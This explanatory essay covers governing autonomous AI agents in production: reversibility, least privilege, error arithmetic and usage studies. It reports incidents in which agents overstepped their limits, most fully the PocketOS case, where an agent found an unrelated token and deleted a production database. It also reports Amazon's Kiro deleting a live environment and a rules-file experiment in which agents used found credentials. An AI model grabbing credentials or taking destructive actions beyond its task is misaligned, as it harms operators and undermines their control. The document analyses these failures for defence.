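# Autonomous AI agents in high-consequence settings and the problem of governing them in production

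## What makes a setting high-consequence for an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, with limited human direction. Agents write and release software, answer customers, prepare insurance requests, look after servers, renew prescriptions and drive cars. Most of this work involves mistakes that are easy to fix, such as filing an invoice in the wrong folder. A setting is high-consequence when one wrong action can destroy records, injure a passer-by or send money where nobody can get it back, and the people in charge may find out too late to do anything. Governing agents in these settings means deciding what an agent may do, which actions need a person's consent first, who can stop it and who answers for the damage.

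### A refund, step by step

A furniture shop might use an agent to handle complaints about damaged deliveries. When a customer writes that a table arrived with a cracked leg, the shop's software passes the message to a language model, along with a list of actions the model can request: look up an order, view delivery photos, issue a refund or email a customer. The model outputs a request to look up the order, and the software runs the lookup and returns the result. The model then requests the photos, and the exchange continues until it requests a refund of £340 and then an email to the customer.

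Each of those requests, once carried out, is a tool call, meaning one action that an agent takes through software. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions and runs its actions. The model only writes text, and the harness sends the money. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide for programmers from the company behind the Claude models, likewise says that Claude emits tool calls and the harness handles them. The shop can therefore use the harness to log, question or block a refund before it goes out.

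The payment company requires a credential to move money, and the harness keeps one. A credential is a key, token or password that lets its holder act on a system. The shop probably has two, one for staging, a test copy of the payment system, and one for production, the live system that real customers depend on. The same tool call moves pretend money in staging and real money in production, and a single line in a settings file can determine which.

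Suppose the shop wants no refund above £500. It can give the model a written instruction, which the model may fail to follow. Or it can set an enforced limit by having the payment company refuse any larger refund on that key, whatever the model does.

A chatbot given the same complaint would draft an apology and perhaps recommend a refund, but a clerk would still have to issue it. Ordinary automation has issued refunds itself for decades, but it follows a rule that a programmer fixed in advance, such as refunding the customer if the warehouse scanned the return within 30 days. Anyone can read that rule and list everything it will do. An agent starts from an aim and chooses its own steps, so it can handle the cracked leg, but nobody can write out beforehand what it will do. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber security agencies from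 five countries distinguish agentic systems similarly, by their loosely specified objectives and their ability to plan and act without continuous human intervention.

### Where one mistake costs a great deal

A setting is high-consequence if a single wrong action there can cause serious harm that is hard to reverse, contain or notice in time. Of these, reversibility matters most. If an agent edits the wrong file in a system that keeps old versions, someone can restore the old version, but no one can undo a sent email or a cryptocurrency payment. Reversibility often depends more on the surrounding system than on the action. Some databases keep deleted records for a week, while others wipe them at once. This difference mattered a great deal to PocketOS, a software company, when an agent deleted its production database. Some mistakes are only partly reversible. If an agent sends £340 to the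 wrong customer, the shop can ask for the money back and may get it.

A separate factor is how much damage a single action can do if it goes wrong, which engineers call its blast radius. An agent could issue the same £340 refund with a key limited to that order or with one that controls the shop's whole payment account, but the second key has a much larger blast radius. The five countries' agencies give everyday examples of access that is too broad: a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

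Damage can also spread from one part of a system to another. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the idea of tight coupling central to the study of accidents. In a tightly coupled system, each part feeds directly into the next, with little slack in which to catch an error. Ten coupled steps that each go right 99% of the time all go right only about 90% of the time. The agencies describe a worse, hypothetical case in which a small flaw makes several agents hand unclear subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce made-up results, and others accept these as true. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) predicts more generally that as agents take more actions and their systems grow more coupled, the risk of irreversible harm should rise faster than error rates alone would suggest. The paper is theoretical and its prediction still needs data,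 but it proposes a practical measurement, which is counting how many deployments, repairs and credential changes AI tools start and how often people overrule them.

An agent's speed matters only in relation to how quickly people can intervene. If a payroll run takes until evening to clear, a clerk who notices an error at lunch can still cancel it. The supervisor of a self-driving car has only a second or two to react, and an agent with a command line may finish a deletion before the person watching has read the command. Slow detection is also harmful, because an error can grow while nobody notices it. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) describes AI agents for insurance work whose mistakes are discovered only later, as financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment. An attacker who takes over an agent can lengthen the delay by using its credentials,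 because the logs then show a trusted agent doing permitted things. People can correct only the errors they learn about, which is why the engineer Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents emphasizes feedback.

How consequential a setting is also depends on who bears the loss. A shop that uses an agent to issue refunds chose that agent and profits from it, so a wrong refund is mostly the shop's own problem. A pedestrian has no agreement with the owner of a driverless car. A patient whose records leak through a hospital's agent never weighed the agent's convenience against its risk, and may not know it exists. These people cannot protect themselves by reading the terms or choosing another supplier, so the case for outside rules is stronger.

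Finally, some legal duties are non-delegable, which means that a particular person or firm may hand over the work but stays answerable for it. Where the law requires a licensed prescriber, for example, software can prepare the prescription, but the prescriber answers for it. When an agent does the work, the person who carries the duty may have seen none of the steps, and signing off on a process that nobody could follow is a poor way to meet that duty.

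A setting can be dangerous without having all these properties, and the useful controls depend on which ones it has. A driverless car can harm strangers quickly, but crashes are obvious, so a stop button suits it. Insurance approvals move slowly, and a clerk can reverse most of them if somebody notices the problem in time. A stop button is nearly useless there, and regular checks of past decisions would help far more.

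### The same model with different keys

These properties depend on how a model is deployed, not on the model itself. The same model can draft poems in a chat window or administer a bank's servers, and it would be odd to call it safe or unsafe without knowing which it is doing. The five countries' agencies say that the privileges an organisation gives its agents "directly determine the level of risk they can introduce". In one of their scenarios, an organisation gives an agent the job of installing security patches and, to save trouble, lets it write anywhere in the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply the patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. A model with better judgement might have refused the second request, but an agent without permission to alter the logs could not have complied, no matter who asked or how.

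Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, makes the argument more general in *How are AI agents used?* (2026). Stein separates an agent's autonomy and the complexity of its goals from its action space, the set of things its tools let it do in the world. The model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, while the tools determine whether that misbehaviour can turn into harmful action. An agent that can only read and reason cannot empty a bank account, though it may still deceive its user.

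People also choose how much autonomy an agent has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from the agent's capabilities and operating environment. It defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer, the last of which gives the agent the most freedom. The furniture shop could run the same model at any of these levels.

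The model still matters, because one that misreads fewer requests makes fewer wrong refunds, and an agent with no permissions is safe but useless. But the harness affects how capable an agent is as well as how restricted it is. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), which summarises talks with financial firms about cyber defence, suggests that the benefits may depend as much on harness design as on the model. In separate advice, the Australian Signals Directorate reports that a capable harness directing mid-tier models can match the results of top-tier ones. Both sources are discussing usefulness, but if a harness can improve a weaker model's results that much, testing the model alone will also misjudge how much damage the finished agent could do.

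Permissions are harder to apply in practice than in theory because many agents work through a command line, a single tool that can do almost anything. Anthropic points out that such a tool gives the harness only a string of text, in the same form for every action, whereas a dedicated "issue refund" tool gives it an amount and a recipient to check. Its guide recommends dedicated tools for actions that need a security boundary and suggests reversibility as a good test of which actions should require the user's confirmation. The guide also urges programmers to keep removing parts of the harness as models improve. This makes sense for workarounds for a model's old weaknesses, but a careless programmer could remove a safeguard too.

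### How rare errors add up

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day, 0.8% of them are irreversible, and the agent gets one in 1,000 of those irreversible calls wrong. The 0.8% comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), while the volume and error rate are invented for the example.

The agent then makes 80 irreversible calls a day and, at 99.9% accuracy, an average of 0.08 irreversible errors, or one about every 12.5 days. Over 30 days it makes 2,400 irreversible calls. The chance that all of them are right is 0.999^2400, or about 9%, so the chance of at least one irreversible error is about 91% over the month and nearly 100% over a quarter.

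The shop can change any of the inputs:

| Change | Irreversible calls a day | Average gap between errors | Chance of at least one in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 12.5 days | 91% |
| Remove the permission behind half the irreversible calls | 40 | 25 days | 70% |
| Make nine in ten of them recoverable | 8 | 125 days | 21% |
| Use a model that errs a tenth as often | 80 | 125 days | 21% |
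| Run ten times as many calls | 800 | 1.25 days | almost 100% |

Making nine in ten irreversible actions recoverable helps as much as using a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes. A shop can make the actions recoverable with ordinary engineering, such as holding outgoing payments for an hour, keeping deleted records for a week, and queuing emails before sending them. It can make these changes this month and check that they work. Getting a model that much better depends on someone else, and the shop would struggle to prove that it had one.

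Sorting calls by reversibility also makes human approval feasible, where a person consents to an action before the agent carries it out. At two minutes each, 80 approvals take a person 2 hours and 40 minutes a day, while approving all 10,000 calls would take 333 hours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that people cannot approve every action as chains of action grow longer, so it recommends human decisions at set points, according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. This works only if the harness can identify which calls are irreversible and the person deciding keeps paying attention.

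The example is too simple in two ways. First, it counts errors but ignores their size, and most irreversible errors are small (Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer). Limiting the damage each error can do would reduce the loss without changing any figure in the table. Second, it treats errors as independent, but real errors cluster. A wrong price list or a malicious instruction hidden in a web page can produce fifty bad refunds in an afternoon after three months without any. The average may stay the same, but the shop then has fewer bad days, and those days are much worse.

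### What a clean record proves

Even if the shop's agent runs for a month without an irreversible error, its true error rate may not be zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addresses the same problem in surgery, where some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. It recommends a formula, credited to Hanley and now known as the rule of three. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, then with 95% confidence its true rate is below roughly 3/n. The approximation is good when n is above 30.

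If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If the shop's agent makes 2,400 irreversible calls in a month without an error, that puts its error rate below about one in 800, which is not enough to show the one in 1,000 that the example assumed. At 80 calls a day, the shop needs 3,000 error-free calls, or 37.5 days, to show one in 1,000, and 30,000, or more than a year, to show one in 10,000. However busy the agent is, a month without errors is compatible with an average of up to three errors a month over similar months.

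The rule can make agents look safer than they are, for at least two reasons. It assumes that the trials resemble each other and future use, but the old count no longer applies once there is a new model version, tool or type of customer. It also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence on the harms of medical treatments, recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for adverse events whenever they report none, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Where detection is slow, an agent may have a clean record only because complaints have not arrived yet.

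### How people use agents so far

The 0.8% in the example comes from Anthropic's February 2026 analysis of 998,481 tool calls, randomly sampled from the service other companies use to build on its models. The 0.8% that were irreversible come to about 8,000 calls. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all the calls. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

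Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the traffic, so they had a Claude model score each call for risk and autonomy, based on the developer's instructions and the conversation so far. Risk ranged from 1, for an action with no consequences if it goes wrong, to 10, for one that could cause substantial harm. Autonomy ranged from 1, for following explicit orders, to 10, for operating independently. Anthropic set no criteria for the scores in between and relied on the model's general judgement. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while releasing bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy.

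Anthropic warns that the scores are useful for comparing actions but mean little as absolute values. Some comparisons still look strange. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk, lower than the bug fixes, even though a bad trade cannot be reversed. The researchers could not tell whether the trades were real, and they suspect that many of the riskiest-looking calls were security tests.

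The 73% figure also has limitations. Manual checks showed that the model sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figure as an upper bound. But some customers may have people checking results later, out of Anthropic's sight, which would make the figure too low. Being "involved in some way" also means much less than approving the action. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

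The 0.8% figure is not a reliable estimate for a hospital or a bank. The method assesses each call separately, so if an agent deleted a backup and then the original, each step might look recoverable. The sample also favours long programming jobs with hundreds of small file edits, and the analysis excludes any kind of task that only a few customers perform, which is where an unusual and dangerous use would be.

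The same study covered Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose full sessions the company can follow. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them, and uses it to argue against rules that would require approval of every action. Although Anthropic sells the product, its interpretation is plausible for software, where people can run tests and go back to an earlier version. It applies poorly to irreversible actions, because interrupting an agent after it has sent a payment can't stop the payment.

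Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners who build AI agents, collecting responses between July and October 2025, and interviewed 20 teams. Their best-known finding is that 68% of agents in live use run at most 10 steps before a person steps in. (The abstract has "at most 10" steps and the body of the paper "fewer than 10".) That is about 41 of 60 systems, because only 86 responses concerned systems in production or on trial with users, and only 60 of those answered the question. With a sample of that size, chance alone could move the figure by some 12 percentage points either way. The respondents also lean toward the researchers' own professional networks.

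The interviews are more persuasive because they show what the builders did and why. Sixteen of the 20 teams had their agents follow a workflow predefined by people, which makes those agents closer to ordinary automation than the word "agent" suggests. One team's agent investigates faults in live systems with read-only access and writes a report for an engineer. Other teams have software check an agent's changes in an isolated test environment before they reach production, or give the agent the same access rights as the employee it is helping. Most of these measures are enforced limits. The builders had found reliability their hardest problem, and they dealt with it by limiting what a failure could affect.

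Newer figures suggest that people, or at least programmers, are letting agents do more on their own. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user instruction led to about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Over those seven months, the share of sessions spent on releasing, configuring, monitoring and otherwise operating software, the kind of work that can affect production systems, rose from 14% to 21%. The study leaves out sessions that run with no person at the keyboard, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity.

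Stein studied 177,436 tools published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026 through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Tools that change something, rather than read or analyse it, grew from 27% to 65% of downloads. General-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer, made up 14% of the tools but 45% of downloads, which supports the worry about permissions that are hard to define. Most of the tools that make changes serve medium-stakes work like editing files, but tools for financial transactions are growing fast. Stein uses downloads as a measure of use, but cautions that they may mostly reflect developers trying things out.

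None of these studies measured how often irreversible actions turn out to be wrong, so the one in 1,000 above is a guess. An organisation that wants a better number for its own agent will have to count how many of that agent's irreversible actions were wrong.

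## The deletion of PocketOS's production database

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS without being asked to. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The data was recovered on Sunday. The founder of PocketOS and the company that stored the data both published accounts within four days of the deletion, so it is possible to work out which safeguards failed and which would have been enough.

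### What the agent did

PocketOS's agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS rented its servers and storage from Railway, a hosting firm. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the day after the deletion.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a unit of storage attached to a service. Deleting the volume required a credential, so the agent searched for one and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web addresses. The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token, the command to delete a volume and the volume's ID.

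Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. This erased PocketOS's live data and the volume's backups. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup PocketOS could still find was three months old.

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. Meanwhile, PocketOS restored the old backup, and Crane spent Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

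### What the task was and how much data came back

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure rather than only in a test environment. Crane says the task was in staging. In Railway's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that it was trying to fix something unrelated, which fits Crane's version. Most likely, the work was in staging and the token gave the agent a way into production. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab describes the task in more detail.

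Reports disagree about whether PocketOS got its data back because the recovery came after Crane's post. Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data, which was true when Crane wrote the post. On Sunday 26 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). They were counting from when Cooper contacted Crane, by which time PocketOS had been without its recent data for about two days.

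Railway could restore the data because it keeps off-site copies in case of disasters such as a fire or hardware failure, even for customers who haven't set up backups. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable on Railway's website, so some of the data Crane thought had been destroyed may only have been hidden.

### Why the "confession" is weak evidence

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, had not read Railway's documentation and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents this as the agent going on the record, and most of the news coverage led with it.

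The reply is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. The model wrote it afterwards, when asked about the disaster, with its rules available to quote. In that position, a model can write a convincing explanation whether or not it matches the process that produced the command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes a similar point and notes that agents can be sycophantic, telling users what they seem to want to hear. The reply also overstates the offence. The safety rule it quotes at length bans destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command, though it goes against the spirit of the rule.

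A log of what the agent wrote and ran before the deletion would be better evidence. Better still, someone could recreate the situation in a test system and run it many times, changing one thing at a time.

Anthropic's earlier observations of the same model are also more useful than the confession, because they don't depend on the model's explanation of itself. In its safety report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic noted an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model was operating a computer, though not enough to change its decision to release it. NDTV quotes another finding from the report, "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal trials, which is close to what happened at PocketOS.

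### Which repair would have been enough

Better judgement alone would have prevented the loss, because a model that stopped to ask about the credential mismatch would not have deleted anything. But PocketOS could not buy that judgement, since it was already paying for Anthropic's flagship model and a better one would only have made a bad guess less likely.

PocketOS had its own project rules in addition to Cursor's. A rule that specifically banned deleting volumes or using credentials meant for other jobs might have prevented the deletion, but the model could have ignored that rule too. Crane doesn't mention whether PocketOS had set Cursor to ask before running commands, a setting that would have given a person a chance to stop the request.

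A narrower token would have prevented the deletion, as long as the agent couldn't find a more powerful one. If the token had only been able to manage web addresses, Railway would have refused the request to delete the volume. Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for giving a person or program only the access its task needs.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have had such a token. Crane says every Railway token effectively gave full access. Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed, limited to a workspace, a project or one environment within a project, but admits that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. These limits restrict where a token works, though, and PocketOS needed a limit on what the token could do. The company's web addresses presumably belonged to the production system,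 so even a token limited to production might have been able to delete the production volume. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that connect to a customer's account. Keeping the token out of files the agent could read would have been simpler.

Whether a confirmation step would have helped depends on who had to confirm. If Railway had only required the volume's name, the agent could probably have typed it. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as one sent to a person by text message or email. That would have prevented the deletion if the person had read the message carefully.

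Railway instead extended to software requests the 48-hour delay it already applied when customers deleted a volume through its website. Customers can cancel the deletion during that time. The delay would have been enough for PocketOS, because Crane noticed the deletion within minutes. It also suits automated release scripts, which run with nobody there to answer a question. It would not help a company that notices the problem after 48 hours.

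Separate backups would have limited the loss to whatever had changed since the last copy, though they would not have stopped the deletion. Wherever the backups are stored, the token that can delete the data must not be able to delete them too. The customer also has to be able to find and restore them. Railway's off-site copies saved the data but did not help the rental firms on Saturday morning.

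### What the companies changed

Besides the 48-hour delay, Railway now delays the deletion of backups, and it has promised to make clearer what access each token gives. It also encourages customers to connect agents through its own service, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. But an agent that can read files and run commands can still use any other token it finds, which is how PocketOS's agent got around Railway's existing protections. Abdelwahab's claim that the service makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

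Tom's Hardware had found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about the deletion by the time the data was restored. ABC's report mistakenly credits Railway's new guardrails to Cursor. Cursor later introduced an automatic check on agents' actions, which Gomes and McPeak present in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* as a way to reduce approval prompts. They don't mention PocketOS, so any connection is a guess. Cursor's documentation now describes the check and its lists of pre-approved commands as a best-effort guardrail, not a hard security boundary, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026).

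PocketOS hasn't been put off. Crane told ABC News that the company would go on using AI every day.

### Do written instructions protect production?

Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice and that the systems an agent connects to must enforce the rules. One deletion shows that instructions can fail, but not how often they fail or whether they help.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026), published in November, reports an experiment on the rules files that programmers leave in a project for agents to read. Dhuri, an independent researcher, wrote a 278-word rules file and had four programming agents work on small software projects under three conditions: with the rules file, with no file, and with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri turned off the agents' permission prompts to test the file by itself, and published the predictions and scoring code the day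 before the runs began.

Three of the agents also faced four kinds of temptation. In one, which closely resembles the PocketOS case, the agent's token has expired or belongs to the wrong environment, a more powerful token sits in a file that the task doesn't need, and the documentation describes a destructive command. The others were a forbidden route around a refusal, a malicious instruction hidden in the project, and a recommendation to install an invented software package. The rules file for these tests included an extra rule, which in the PocketOS-like case was never to use a credential the agent was not given for the task. Each agent tried five projects per temptation under each condition, which makes 15 runs per temptation under each condition and 180 in all.

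For every temptation except the software package, Dhuri also built an enforced limit, a filter between the agent and a mock online service. The filter contained no AI model. It compared each request with a fixed list, then blocked and logged the forbidden ones.

A mistake in Dhuri's script spoiled the main comparison. The runs with the rules file and those with no file were supposed to be done both with and without the filter, but the script did them only with it. Dhuri could count the attempts that the filter blocked, but could not measure how often agents would have succeeded without it. One of the four agents had also run out of prepaid credit, which left 15 runs per condition when the plan required at least 20 for a verdict. All four predictions about the temptations received no verdict. Of the other five, three were inconclusive, one was not tested, and one, about cost, was partly supported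 for a single agent.

No agent destroyed any data, but agents made 11 forbidden requests across 5 of the 90 filtered runs, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. The filter blocked them all. The agent in all five runs was OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. In one run it sent seven requests to the destructive address, trying more than one credential. With the neutral file and no filter, forbidden requests reached the mock service in 7 of 45 runs, although the service itself refused them in 3.

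Claude Code never used the powerful token in 15 runs of the PocketOS-like test. It was running Opus 5.5, a newer model than the one PocketOS used. At the 95% confidence level, though, this result is still compatible with Claude Code using the token in up to 18% of runs.

There is some evidence that the rules file worked. OpenCode used the powerful token in all five runs without a file and in four of five with the neutral file. With the rules file, no found token reached the service, although the filter blocked one attempt to use an administrator's token. Five runs is very few, but they did test the behaviour that PocketOS needed to prevent, which is an agent using a token it has found.

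The file also did harm. It told agents to do exactly what each task asked and to require a special key on any request that might be sent twice, so that a repeated payment request would not charge someone twice. OpenAI's Codex CLI applied the second rule to requests that the tasks hadn't mentioned. Its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores moved by less than 2.5 points. The result is more worrying for anyone who relies on a rules file because Codex CLI's interpretation was reasonable, yet it differed from that of the other three agents.

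Other research that Dhuri cites suggests that instructions can have large effects. In one experiment, agents followed the existing code instead of an outdated instruction file in 4.2% of choices, and adding a single sentence raised that share to 91.4%. In another, turning written rules into software checks raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%. Written instructions are useful because they can make a bad action much rarer. Crane's conclusion is still right about production, because instructions can't make the action impossible and an agent that makes thousands of tool calls a day will get many chances to ignore them.

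Enforced limits have weaknesses too. Dhuri's filter blocked only what was on its list, and PocketOS might not have listed volume deletion, since nobody there knew the token allowed it. People also make mistakes when setting limits up. Dhuri's script applied the filter to the wrong runs and accidentally left four AI companies' access keys where every agent could read them. One agent printed all four, though no agent used another company's key. In December 2025, according to Crane, a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that is supposed to stop the agent from making changes.

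### Similar deletions

PocketOS was not the first company to lose a database this way. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, which sells AI programming tools, wiped a customer's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Prisma, a database software company, lists that case and another in which an agent responded to a warning about a database's structure by deleting 87 tables. Lists like this can't show how common the problem is, because Prisma sells a product that it says prevents such accidents, and companies that lose data quietly have little reason to publicise it.

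TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes another loss, at the education site DataTalks.Club. A Claude Code agent deleted the production database while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. The site's owner, Grigorev, paid for faster support, and Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours. Grigorev then added backups in more places, daily restore tests, and settings that block deletion, but changed nothing about the agent.

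## Amazon's outages and its new sign-off rules

Unlike PocketOS, a small company with few safeguards of its own, Amazon has thousands of engineers and decades of practice at keeping services running. It still had trouble involving AI tools twice within three months, first in its cloud business in December 2025 and then in its online shop in March 2026. Press coverage often conflates the two episodes, but different systems failed for different reasons. Amazon disputes that AI was the cause in either case. It also denies introducing the rule that made the second episode well known, which would have required senior engineers to sign off on their junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes.

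### The December interruption

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing and storage to other companies from groups of data centres called regions. In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, failed in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China.

The Financial Times broke the story in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to GeekWire's summary, the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own programming agent, make changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings that the service ran on. Rebuilding from scratch is a normal repair in staging, but in production it leaves customers without service until the rebuild is finished. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*, a senior AWS employee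 said that engineers had let the AI resolve the issue "without intervention" and called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected a single service in one of its 39 regions, didn't affect computing, storage or databases, and led to no customer inquiries. The problem was a misconfigured role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon argued the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. It called the interruption brief but didn't say how long it lasted.

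The Financial Times also reported a second outage, which Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* links to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Both sides therefore seem to accept that a second event happened, but Amazon denies that it happened in AWS.

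### The March outages

Amazon's retail site had four high-severity incidents in a single week (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). In the worst, on Thursday 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Downdetector, a website that collects outage reports, received more than 22,000 (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). At the time, Amazon blamed the outage on "a software code deployment".

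Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, used a weekly technology meeting on 10 March to examine what had gone wrong. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. The deletion could mean that a manager thought the claim was either wrong or embarrassing.

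Amazon replied that the outages were unrelated, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. None of the outages involved AWS. Amazon added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its original claims.

Amazon did not identify the outage in which the engineer followed the bad advice. It may have been much smaller than the six-hour failure, so the evidence doesn't fully support the headline on Roytburg's article, which blames the wiki advice for the site's crashes.

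### What "user error, not AI" can mean

According to Financial Times sources cited in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as human workers, but their output did not get the approval a worker's changes would normally need. If that is right, Kiro had its operator's access without the usual check by a second person.

Amazon is correct that the role mattered. A narrower role would have blocked the command to delete the live environment, whether it came from Kiro, an engineer or an ordinary script.

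But Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon went further and called the AI tools' involvement a "coincidence". The role made the deletion possible, and if the sources are right, Kiro's decision caused it. The tool's involvement would be a coincidence only if an engineer doing the same job without Kiro had been about as likely to delete the environment. Amazon has offered no evidence of that, and it seems unlikely.

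Companies often give engineers more access than they need, partly because they expect people to hesitate. Someone about to delete a live system will usually ask a colleague first. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* describes a June 2026 interview in which Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, said that agents, unlike people, don't fear losing their jobs or going to jail. Permissions that are tolerable for a careful engineer may therefore be too broad for the engineer's agent.

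Amazon's own security advice is hard to reconcile with the claim that Kiro was like any other tool. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, which summarises the company's 2026 submission to a US standards body, warns that agents may miss ambiguities that people would notice and can act before anyone intervenes. It concludes that excessive privileges are more dangerous when an agent has them, and recommends least privilege and a separate identity for each agent.

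Brandwine also described agents that become fixated on deleting and recreating a database when asked to upgrade it, even without malicious instructions. The Next Web does not connect this behavior with the December event, but it closely resembles what the Financial Times's sources said Kiro did.

CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports AWS's statement that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default and that users configure what it may do. It is unclear whether the engineers had relaxed that setting or one of them approved the deletion, though the phrase "without intervention" suggests the former. Even with the default on, the person giving consent would have been the engineer who started the job and wanted it finished. A second approver is a colleague with less reason to approve the action without checking it.

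In the March case, "user error" describes something different, because a person acted on advice from an AI tool. Amazon's statement that the cause was "unrelated to AI" seems to conflict with its explanation that the tool had given the engineer inaccurate advice. Amazon may have meant that the engineer could have read the old wiki page and made the same mistake. That is possible, but someone reading the page might have noticed how old it was, which a confident answer from an AI tool can hide. Amazon's most useful admission was that its systems let the error have "broader impact than it should have", which is a fault in the systems regardless of who made the mistake.

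Part of the dispute comes from treating cause and responsibility as the same question, although a person can be responsible for an outage that their agent caused. Brandwine says that whoever deployed the agent is still responsible for such an outage. Brandwine also says that Amazon now gives every agent a separate identity, so its logs show an agent acting on behalf of Eric instead of Eric acting. Investigators can use logs like these to work out what the agent did.

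### How the choice of cause determines the remedy

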